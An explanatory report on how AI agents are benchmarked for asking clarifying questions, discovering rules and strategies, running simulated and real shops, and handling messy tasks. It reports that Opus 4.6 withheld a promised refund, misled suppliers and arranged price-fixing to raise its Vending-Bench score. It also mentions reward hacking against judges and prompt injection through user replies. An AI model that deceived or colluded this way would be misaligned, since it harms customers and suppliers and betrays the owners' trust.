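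*Ask or Assume* (2026) describes a system in which one agent looks for missing information and another writes the code. On tasks from SWE-Bench Verified with information removed, the system solved 69.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. It also asked fewer questions on simple tasks than on complex ones. The gain may not carry over fully to other tests. *CONTRA* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that the Ask or Assume approach often missed necessary questions on a different coding benchmark, with models that included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. CONTRA first searches for many possible questions, then discards those that aren't needed.

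### Searching when only the user knows

Agents that search the web can also avoid asking by running another search. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Search Agents Should Ask* with DiscoBench, a set of 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, that contain 463 ambiguous points in total. Answering a question takes several steps, and a description at one step may fit several people or several versions of a product. An agent that picks the wrong one can reach a wrong answer even if it searches competently afterwards. If the agent asks a useful clarifying question, a simulated user gives it a prepared clue.

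Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, the best of 11 models, answered 43.1% of the questions correctly without a hint that they might be ambiguous. The hint raised the average for the ten models with complete results from 28.6% to 33.7%, and the F1 score for detecting ambiguity rose much more, from 45.3% to 64.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 detected far more ambiguous points with the hint, but its final score fell slightly, from 39.8% to 38.9%.

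The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching*, a news report on the experiment, gives the success rates for different ways of handling an ambiguous point. Agents succeeded 93.4% of the time when they searched and then asked, 56.5% when they guessed without asking, and 51.9% when they searched repeatedly and then guessed. The agents chose these strategies themselves, so the points on which they kept searching may have been harder, but more searching was still clearly a poor substitute for asking.

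A model that rarely asks questions may still ask useful ones. Qwen3.6 Max asked only 0.07 questions per task without the hint, but 89.5% of them led to progress. Its main weakness was deciding when to ask.

### The scores of October 2026

In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall HiL-Bench score, with a pass@3 of 24.3% across both kinds of task. By June, Claude Opus 4.7 had reached 27.7%, according to *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the test's page from Scale AI's research group, Scale Labs. Scale Labs' ranking on 22 October put Muse Wonder 1.0 first with 79.7%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 with 66.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 65.3%.

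These scores may not be comparable. The earlier ones are pass@3 results from the SWE-Agent harness, with the same tools and step limits for every model. The October ranking lists scores and margins of error without naming a metric or harness. Its scores look like pass rates, since 79.67% is 239 tasks out of 300 and the margin of error fits the formula behind the June figures, but they could be based on one attempt per task or three. Differences in harness and instructions could matter even more, given how much they changed Codex's results.

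Meta's stake in Scale AI, which runs the test, is another reason to treat the scores with care. Meta makes both Muse models and bought 49% of Scale in June 2025. That doesn't show that Scale favoured them, and favouritism towards Meta can't explain the whole rise, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also scored more than twice as much as any model had in June. Training might explain more of it, since 200 of the 300 tasks are public and the HiL-Bench paper describes a reward for teaching models to ask. Developers may have used either, but outsiders can't tell.

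The jump in pass rates also exaggerates how much agents have improved at asking. If both scores are pass@3 and agents resolve four gaps independently, a rise from 24% to 80% means the chance of resolving each gap rose from about 55% to about 80%. That is still a large improvement in six months. Agents may have achieved it by asking more questions, which an Ask-F1 score for each model would show.

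### What an interruption costs

A question takes the user's time and may leave the agent idle until the user replies, so Pu and colleagues compared agents by their gain per question. The researchers altered tasks from three benchmarks to make 285 versions with missing information, and ran five models, the newest from late 2025, with and without a simulated user.

On 100 tasks that required software tools, the user's help raised pass@3 by 32 points for both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet gained 0.17 points per question and GPT-5.2 gained 0.07, so GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions for the same improvement. Many of its questions combined several requests.

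A high gain per question can also mean that an agent asks too little. In tasks set in a simulated company, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question, 0.24, but it asked in only 18% of its runs, and its pass@3 rose by just 4.8 points. On software tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its runs and gained 22 points, while Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and gained none.

Pu and colleagues also varied what the prompt told Sonnet 4.5 about the user. The model asked 266 questions when the user was described as waiting in a live session to help, and 124 when the user was described as a busy executive to be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. Help from the waiting user raised the score for partial progress by 25.6 points, and help from the executive raised it by 16.7. The 142 additional questions brought 8.9 more points, or about 0.06 each, compared with an average of about 0.13 for the executive's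 124.

Sonnet also asked less when the missing detail turned out to be harmless. These results suggest that a model can weigh a stated downside, whereas the agents in UnderSpecBench hardly responded to the harm a wrong guess could do. But each description of the user was only a short note in the prompt, and nobody measured how much the interruptions would have burdened a real executive.

Ask-F1 doesn't measure that either, and it treats all gaps as equally important. In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues propose separating uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty in the model's own predictions, which would help an agent ask only when the user's answer could matter. The answers also carry a security risk. Siegel (2026) explains in *When AI Agents Ask, Attackers Can Answer* that an attacker's instructions can reach the agent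 inside a reply it trusts.

### Users who know the answer

Agents might score higher or lower with real people, because simulated users are more helpful than people in some ways and less helpful in others. Simulated users reply at once, don't get tired of questions and don't misremember. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may be more cooperative than a real user. But the simulated human in HiL-Bench never volunteers information. If an agent asked a colleague "Is there anything unusual about these version numbers?", the colleague would probably explain the problem and might mention others, while the simulated human could dismiss the question as too broad.

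A more basic limitation is that every gap in HiL-Bench has one correct answer, written down in advance. The annotators had to record exact values, such as a particular separator with no spaces around it, rather than "use an appropriate separator". This makes the grading consistent, but it leaves out most of what made the monthly report difficult. If an agent asks the manager what "more useful" means, she may not know until she has seen a draft. She may say "shorter" and then complain that the regional figures are gone, or the sales director may disagree with her.

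The agent might handle a request like hers better by writing a rough version, listing the assumptions behind it and letting her correct them. That version would fail HiL-Bench unless every assumption happened to be right. The agent would also get no credit for a question that helped her decide what she wanted, because no recorded answer would match it.

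## Tests in which the agent must discover the rules or the strategy

An agent can resolve some kinds of uncertainty only by trying things, because asking the user would not settle them. For example, a shopkeeper finds out whether people will pay $3 for a drink by charging that price, and a player without a rulebook finds out what a button does by pressing it. Researchers have tested this kind of learning using games without instructions, repeated choices with unknown payoffs, and small shops that an agent runs for weeks or months.

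### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the successor to Chollet's grid puzzles, is a set of 135 games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. On each turn the agent sees a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours, then presses one of five keys, clicks on a cell or undoes its last move. Some games offer only some of these actions. The prompt says that the agent is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but doesn't explain what the keys do or what counts as winning. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers avoided words, numbers, recognizable pictures and similarities to existing games, so that knowledge from outside the game would help as little as possible.

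In the public game ls20, the player moves through a maze and has to bring a symbol to a target that shows a matching one. A successful first attempt might go like this:

1. The player presses the direction keys and sees which object on the screen moves, and what blocks it.
2. It steps on a switch in the maze and notices that a symbol in a distant part of the screen has changed.
3. It guesses that this symbol has to match the one at the target, and uses the switch until it does.
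4. It walks to the target and the next level begins, which is the first confirmation that the guess was right.

Later levels combine and extend what the player has learned. *Memento 3* (2026) notes that in the last level of ls20, the player can see only the nearby part of the map, so even the current state of the game is partly hidden.

Early models often noticed the right details but drew the wrong conclusions. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays with coding agents and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5 mistook the game ls20 for Breakout, an old bat-and-ball arcade game, and spent its moves testing that idea. In another game, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified by its sixth action which key turned a bucket and which poured paint, but it never worked out that it should use both to copy a pattern in the corner.

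A model could also complete a level with a wrong hypothesis about the rules. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of a third game in 37 actions under the mistaken hypothesis that a click teleported its character. The first level could be completed despite this mistake, but the second required the actual rule, which involved matching shapes and pushing them. The model kept clicking on targets until the run failed.

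### Scoring against people

An agent that tries everything would eventually finish many levels, so the score depends on how many actions it needs. For each completed level it is

$$S = \min\!\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^{2}\right)$$

where $a$ is the number of actions the agent took and $h$ is roughly the median among the people who completed that level. (The paper's formula squares the cap as well, but its text gives 115% as the maximum.) Thinking costs nothing. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the median person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%, although in official tests ARC Prize stops the agent after five times the human number.

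Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose an agent matches the human figure on the first level, takes twice as many actions on each of the next two, and then gets stuck. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 15%. Even with perfect efficiency it couldn't have scored more than 6/15, or 40%, because it completed only three levels.

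ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished every level on their first attempt. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. Six of 13 players finished ls20, all ten finished the easiest game, and only two of 14 finished one of the hardest. Across the public games, people finished in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. An average person would therefore score well below 100%. OpenAI estimates that human testers averaged 48% on the public games.

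### From 0.5% to 99.9%

The scores below come from the semi-private set, 55 games that ARC Prize doesn't publish but runs on companies' models through their online services.

| Model | Date | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | Standard | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July 2026 | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | Standard | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Standard | 62.7% |
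| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The figure for Opus 4.6 uses the scoring rules of April 2026, when ARC Prize began comparing systems with the median human instead of the second-best and raised the cap on each level from 100% to 115%. Opus 5's score, from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), was nearly four times the previous record. It comes from the "high" reasoning setting because the testing window was too short to try the maximum. Astra scored 54.8% at "high" in the same harness, so its lead over Opus 5 is large but smaller than it appears in the table.

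ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also compares Astra's play with that of people. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model works out how a game operates, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI even after models began to finish the games. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, while the human testers received about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

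### What the two harnesses measure

The standard harness carries a model's visible replies from one turn to the next, and the model has to decide what to write in them. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning and condenses long histories with the provider's own software.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much the harness matters. OpenAI's engineers found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When the engineers kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but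 ARC Prize's own tests of Astra also suggest that the harness matters. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness.

The adapter contains no hints about the games, so Astra must have worked out the rules itself. Much of the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% therefore reflects how well the system keeps what it has learned. That depends on both the model and the software around it, so a company that deploys an agent needs both. A product that discards the model's earlier reasoning may well lose some of the ability behind the higher figure.

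A harness can also give the model knowledge of the games. In the foundation's early tests, researchers built harnesses after studying three public games. With one of these, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet objects to harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use. The adapter is fair by that standard. But much of the press compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which exaggerates the improvement in the model because the two scores came from different harnesses.

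Scores on the public games are weaker evidence still. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a self-reported 100% from July 2026, and the foundation released a program that gets 100% by replaying human moves. A later result from the competition track is more informative. Entrants there must use open models on a single graphics processor, without internet access, and finish a hidden set of games in nine hours. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, November 2026) reported a score of 16.53 on this track, compared with 1.21 for the winner of the competition's first milestone. Systems with little computing power were also improving quickly, but remained far behind Astra.

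### Seeing the board and finding the rules

An agent might fail at ls20 because it can't infer the rules, or because it receives the screen as 4,096 numbers and can't tell where the walls are. Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the opening level of ls20 in several forms. With the raw numbers, the model used 200 to 300 actions and never finished. With a picture, it finished in 12 to 24 actions, and adding a description of the layout and the ability to run code reduced that to 6. People take about 10. Banwait concludes that perception is the main bottleneck, but the test was a single trial on one level.

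The foundation disagrees, arguing that perception isn't what limits the models because the right handcrafted strategy lets a model solve some games through the ordinary interface. This argument is weakened by the fact that a harness that lets the model analyse past screens with code may be helping it perceive the games.

In *DiG-bench*, Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) translated five ARC-AGI-3 games into text. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all five in about as many steps as people took, though it had scored 0.40% on the official test. Five games is a small sample, and the translation may have made the games easier in ways beyond the change in format, but the result suggests that the March 2026 scores understated how well models could infer simple rules.

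DiG-bench has 70 new text games with strange rules. The observations are short strings, often a single line, and each action is one character. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, liars tell the truth when honest characters outnumber them. The player must also discover the winning condition of each level. Many games include a sandbox for experiments that don't count towards the step limit.

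Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the 70 games. When Battleday and colleagues gave it a short description of each game's rules and winning condition, but no advice on strategy, it won 69 and almost stopped using the sandbox. This is unusually clear evidence that the model could plan and carry out a solution, and that its difficulty was discovering the rules.

Claude Opus 5, the best model tested on the full set, won 50 games. Battleday and colleagues tested two models with and without an agentic harness, which adds general tools for managing files, code and memory, and neither did better with it. Running Opus 5 in Prime Agent, a system that had reached 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, didn't improve its results on the hardest games either. Most DiG-bench games are short enough for the model to keep the whole history in context, which may be why better memory helped so little.

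At least one person beat each game on a first attempt, but the players came partly from universities and puzzle-solving communities, and some spent more than an hour on a game. Nobody knows whether a typical person would win 50 games. Most models played each game only once, and the tests ended on 11 August 2026, before GPT-6 Astra was released.

### Hidden goals and unsettled ones

Players of ls20 are not told the goal, but they can work it out from the game alone. The game has one fixed winning condition, the same action in the same state always has the same effect, and the next level appears as soon as the player succeeds. A player who guesses wrong loses only some actions and can try again. In terms of a partially observable decision process, the agent can reveal the hidden state by acting.

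The manager who asked for a "more useful" report, by contrast, may not have decided what she wants, and the agent gets no signal of success comparable to the start of a new level. If it sends a misleading version to the board, it can't start over with the board's opinion unchanged. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals" and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

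Astra's result rules out one explanation for poor work on vague requests, that models can't form and test ideas in a situation nobody has described to them. In September 2026 a model did this very well, under favourable conditions. The remaining difficulty in the manager's case is that there is nothing to test an idea against.

### Trying new options or using known ones

In a game with fixed rules, pressing a key once can show what it does. When results vary by chance, the agent has to decide how often to repeat a test before acting on it. An agent exploits when it chooses the option that has worked best so far, and explores when it tries another to learn about it. Exploring gives up some reward now but may lead to better results later.

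The standard model is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. Suppose a player has five buttons and 100 presses. One button gives a point 60% of the time and the other four each give a point 40% of the time, but the player doesn't know which button is best. A greedy player presses each button once, then always presses the one with the highest average. The best button gives nothing on its first press 40% of the time, and in 87% of those cases at least one other button gives a point. The greedy player then never returns to the best button, because its average stays at zero while the other button's stays above zero. So the player has at least about a 35% chance of using only inferior buttons for the remaining 95 presses, which loses an average of 19 points compared with pressing the best one.

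A well-known remedy, called upper confidence bound, is to press the button with the highest value of

$$\hat{\mu}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_i}}$$

where $\hat{\mu}_i$ is the button's average so far, $n_i$ is the number of times the player has pressed it and $t$ is the total number of presses. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. After 100 presses it is about 3.03 for a button pressed once and 0.43 for one pressed 50 times, so the player keeps returning to neglected buttons.

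In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues gave problems like this one to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, describing the choices in words and varying the prompts, with no extra training. The only combination of model and prompt that explored satisfactorily was GPT-4 asked to reason step by step and given a summary of the number of presses and average payoff for each button instead of a list of past presses. Without the summary, even GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning tended to settle on a button too early and abandon the best one. The summary added no new information, so the improvement came from how the model's history was presented, as with the ARC-AGI-3 harnesses.

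These models are now very old, and later results are mixed. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) found that small Gemma 2 models often described a sound exploration rule correctly but still pressed the button that had given the best results so far. Reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning made them explore more. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) used Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements to create new ones. Most models discovered fewer elements than people did, but OpenAI's reasoning model o1 discovered more.

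AI systems needed far fewer actions to explore rule-bound games in 2026 than in 2025. In ARC Prize's 2025 preview competition, the winning program was a small neural network that learned which actions changed the screen. It needed 255,964 actions to complete 18 levels, and in one game it made nearly 350 clicks before any had an effect. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that each private game allowed up to 96,000 steps, which left plenty of room for trial and error. A year later, Astra was finishing levels in fewer actions than the median person. In DiG-bench, on levels that both beat, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 46 steps and people averaged 49, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

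Neither benchmark provides much evidence about how well agents handle the bandit problem, however. In ARC-AGI-3 an agent rarely needs to repeat an experiment, since the result would be the same, and DiG-bench's comparison leaves out the levels that Gemini failed to beat. An agent could be excellent at deducing fixed rules and still give up on a good option after one bad result, such as a reliable supplier after one late delivery.

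### A simulated vending machine

The goal of running a business leaves the strategy open, and the results are noisy. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from the company Andon Labs, simulates a vending machine business. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate the machine. It has to find suppliers, order stock by email, fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Customers buy according to a formula that depends on price, the day of the week, the season and the weather. None of these steps is difficult, but the benchmark tests whether the agent can keep doing them sensibly over thousands of messages, using notes and databases to store what no longer fits into its context.

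Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and measured net worth at the end, including unsold goods. The variation between runs of the same model was as important as the average:

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| One person, one run | $844 | n/a |

The best model easily beat the human on average, but in its worst run it finished with less than it started with. The comparison is also weak because it includes only one human run.

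In a typical collapse, the agent assumed that an order had arrived because the expected date had come, and tried to stock the machine with goods it didn't have. A person would have checked again the next day. In one run, Claude decided that the business had closed, and when the daily fee continued, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime. These failures didn't cluster around the time the context filled up, so Backlund and Petersson doubt that memory limits caused them. The agent formed a false belief about the state of the business and interpreted everything else to fit it, much as Opus 4.7 did with its teleporting click.

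*Vending-Bench 2*, which Andon Labs released in November 2025, lasts a simulated year and adds suppliers who overcharge, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Each run starts with $500, and the score is the average final bank balance over several runs. Gemini 3 Pro led at first with $5,478, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached $8,018. Both models could keep the business going for the year, but Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000.

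The balance also doesn't show how the agent earned the money. The prompt told agents to do whatever it took to maximize their money. According to Andon Labs, Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and deliberately didn't send it, misled suppliers to get lower prices, and, in a version with several competing machines, organized price-fixing with its rivals. Each of these raised or protected the score. An owner who asked an employee to make as much money as possible would normally expect him to obey the law without being told, and a benchmark that counts only dollars rewards the agent for failing to meet that expectation. Honesty is an omitted attribute in the sense of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, and the agent gave up some of it to make more money.

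A money score is objective, has no low ceiling, and reveals a slow decline that a test of one day's work would miss. But it turns a broad aim into a precise one. "Run a good shop" could mean selling cheap snacks, pleasing customers or making a profit, and a money score measures only the profit.

### A real shop

Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same idea with real customers in *Project Vend* (2025). In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack, while Andon Labs' staff did the physical work. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800.

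The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The agent received better tools, including a customer database and improved records of stock and costs, and a second agent acted as chief executive. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

| Kind of failure | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
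| Planning | Sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and let pass an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15 | Much rarer, once the agent had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price |
| Memory and facts | Told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and invented a conversation with a nonexistent employee | Better records of customers, stock and costs |
| Judgement about people | Gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, though nearly all its customers were Anthropic staff | Believed an employee's claim that a vote had made him chief executive |

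Anthropic credits much of the improvement to procedures such as the compulsory price check. These work because a shop has a clear test for a planning mistake, which is whether the price covers the cost. The model also changed between the phases, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the procedures.

The AI chief executive, another Claude model with much the same inclinations, helped less. It approved requests for lenient treatment, such as discounts and refunds, about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that training to be helpful made both agents act more like friends than shopkeepers. In one case, the agents were keen to sign a contract fixing the price of a future onion delivery, until an employee pointed out that American law has banned trading in onion futures since 1958.

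Anthropic's staff enjoyed testing the agent's limits, so it probably met more manipulation than it would have in an ordinary shop. Even so, these failures would be hard to find in Vending-Bench, where buyers follow a demand formula and don't ask for discounts. They would also be hard to find in ls20, where the player has to work out a maze but nobody is trying to mislead it. The employee who claimed to be chief executive knew what the agent was likely to believe.

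## Whether messier tasks lag behind clean ones

Testing one model can show whether it does worse on vague or messy tasks than on clean ones, but to see whether models are catching up, researchers need results from many models released over several years. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, has collected such results for software and research tasks that range from clean to messy. It expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled human takes to complete it.

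### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method:

1. They collected 170 tasks of very different lengths. In one of the shortest, the model picks the file most likely to contain a password. In one of the longest, which takes a person about eight hours, it speeds up a program for testing trading strategies.
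2. They timed skilled people on the tasks, in more than 800 attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that a few very slow attempts don't distort much. For 21 tasks they relied on researchers' estimates.
3. Each model attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored the results.
4. For each model, they fitted a curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task.

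The curve is

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

where $t$ is the length of the task, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and turns zero into 50%. When $t$ equals $h$ the bracket is zero, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour and a $\beta$ of 0.86. Its chance of success is then 80% on a 12-minute task and 20% on a five-hour one. Real models are similar, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

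The horizon grew from about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling roughly every seven months. According to a January 2026 METR note by one of the paper's main authors, it grew about sixfold over the following nine months, doubling about every three and a half months.

A horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work by itself, and models usually finish much faster than people. A 50% chance also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

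### Sixteen kinds of mess

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, so that people and models have a fair chance. Kwa and colleagues wanted to know how much this makes the models look more capable than they are. For each task that takes people a minute or more, two contractors and a researcher recorded whether it had each of 16 features that make real work harder. A task's messiness is the number of these features it has.

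| Source of difficulty | Features |
|---|---|
| Unclear success | Unstated scoring criteria; an implied purpose that the result must serve; no fully automatic score; no ready way to check the work |
| Costly mistakes | Likely early errors that do permanent damage; no easy return to the starting point; a resource that runs out; an opponent that exploits weaknesses |
| Unsettled surroundings | Changes that happen even if the agent does nothing; effects that are hard to trace to a cause; coordination in real time |
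| Demanding work | Information that the agent must seek out; a novel situation; changes to the agent's own tools or code; lasting improvement of its general abilities; a real problem that nobody has simplified |

Kwa and colleagues illustrate an implied purpose with a request to train a good small language model. The trained model could meet every stated accuracy target and still be useless because it takes a minute to produce each token.

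The average task had a messiness score of 3.2, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that "write a good research paper" would score between 9 and 15, depending on the details.

They then compared each task's actual success rate with the rate that its length predicted. Each additional messiness feature lowered success by about 8.1 percentage points. If two tasks take people equally long, the one with three more features would therefore have a success rate about 24 points lower. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length did not explain ($R^2$ = 0.251), so other differences between tasks matter more.

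The records of failed runs fit this result. Agents had trouble when they got no feedback on whether an answer was right, and they rarely looked for information before they needed it. In one task with an unfamiliar software interface, they knew where to find the documentation but typically guessed the commands first and read it only after an error.

The slope probably overstates how much messiness hurts performance in general, because the researchers chose features they expected to trouble the models of the time. They warn that the relationship may be weaker for much later models. Messier tasks also tended to be longer, and very few were both short and messy, so it is harder to separate the effect of messiness from that of length.

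Messiness doesn't always lower a model's success rate. Kwa and colleagues altered a task in which the agent had to find a fact in a collection of documents, giving the files and folders meaningless names and removing the report's name from the question. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original question mentioned the "AR report", while the report was called "ARA report". The model often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. Without the name, it searched more widely. METR's method would also treat the scrambled version as a longer task, because people needed more time for it. The slope therefore captures only the effect of messiness on models beyond what the extra human time predicts.

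AI systems succeeded less often on messier tasks than on cleaner ones, but improved at a similar rate on both. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau in the messier group.

### What parallel trends imply

If messy work trails clean work by a fixed ratio and both improve at the same rate, messy work is simply late. Suppose that a model's horizon is 8 times shorter on messy tasks and that both horizons double every 4 months. Messy work is then three doublings behind, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and models reach any given length of messy task 12 months after they reach the same length of clean task. In general,

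$$\text{delay} = D \log_2 k$$

where $D$ is the doubling time and $k$ is the ratio of the horizons. The delay doesn't depend on how long the tasks have become.

A slower rate of improvement would be far more serious. If the messy horizon started from the same eightfold gap but doubled every 6 months, it would take 18 months to reach today's clean horizon. It would not reach the clean horizon of month 24 until month 54, by which time the delay would be 30 months. Kwa and colleagues make a similar calculation for o1. If its true horizon were half what they measured, models would reach month-long tasks about 0.6 years later than the trend suggests, compared with 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long.

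The messiness study only loosely supports a constant delay, because it compared success rates rather than horizons, and equal gains in success may take different numbers of doublings. On the curve described above, a rise from 10% to 50% takes about 3.7 doublings, while a rise from 40% to 80% takes 3.0. Messy tasks started from a lower rate, so in this example the same gain would represent more doublings for them than for clean tasks.

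Some doublings in task length may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, but rises fairly steadily with length outside that range. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. An eightfold gap between clean and messy work might cause a short delay at one length and a long one at another.

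### Work that passes the tests but isn't usable

A program scored every task in the messiness study, so the study provides almost no evidence about one of its 16 features, the absence of an automatic score. METR has since studied this by asking people to review code that automatic tests had already checked.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The projects' developers had taken 20 minutes to four hours on each, averaging 1.3 hours. METR considered the requests clear and didn't show the agent the tests. The agent's code passed all of them 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

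METR's researchers then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and found none that a project could have accepted as written. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting or similar faults. In one case the agent's function did exactly what the human version did, but the agent added redundant checks and did not use an existing function that would have done part of the work. The reviewers estimated that each of the four would take an average of 26 minutes to fix, about a third of the time a person had taken to do the whole task.

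The experiment was small, and the reviewers weren't the people who maintained the projects. The projects also had higher standards than many companies would demand. But much of the missing specification was available to an agent that looked for it, since the prompt told the agent to test its solution and run any formatting checks, and the surrounding code showed what good documentation looked like.

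In March 2026, METR (2026) published a larger study with four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, covering 95 problems in SWE-Bench Verified. To allow for the maintainers' own inconsistency, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, without telling them which changes came from people. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68.

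After this adjustment, success was still 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' judgement than by the automatic tests. About half of the changes that passed the tests weren't good enough to accept. METR also converted both results into time horizons:

| Model | By automatic tests | By maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
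| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The ratio for Sonnet 4.5 is about 6, which would mean a delay of roughly 11 months if both horizons doubled every 4 months. But the maintainers' figures don't show a steady doubling, and METR had to extrapolate many of the horizons because the tasks span a narrow range of lengths.

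Whether the gap is widening is much less certain. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, but the standard error was 5.5 points. Among only the models that were the best available when released, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On one of the three projects, acceptance rose faster than the test score. The reasons for rejection also give some cause for optimism. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4, many failures shifted from code that didn't pass the tests to code that worked but was badly written, and Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality.

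The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after a maintainer's comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of acceptable work. Its earlier update suggests that the gap may not last if AI judges can provide a useful training signal for qualities such as readability. But the rubric experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues show that a model can learn to satisfy the judge without improving its work.

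### Beyond a score of 8

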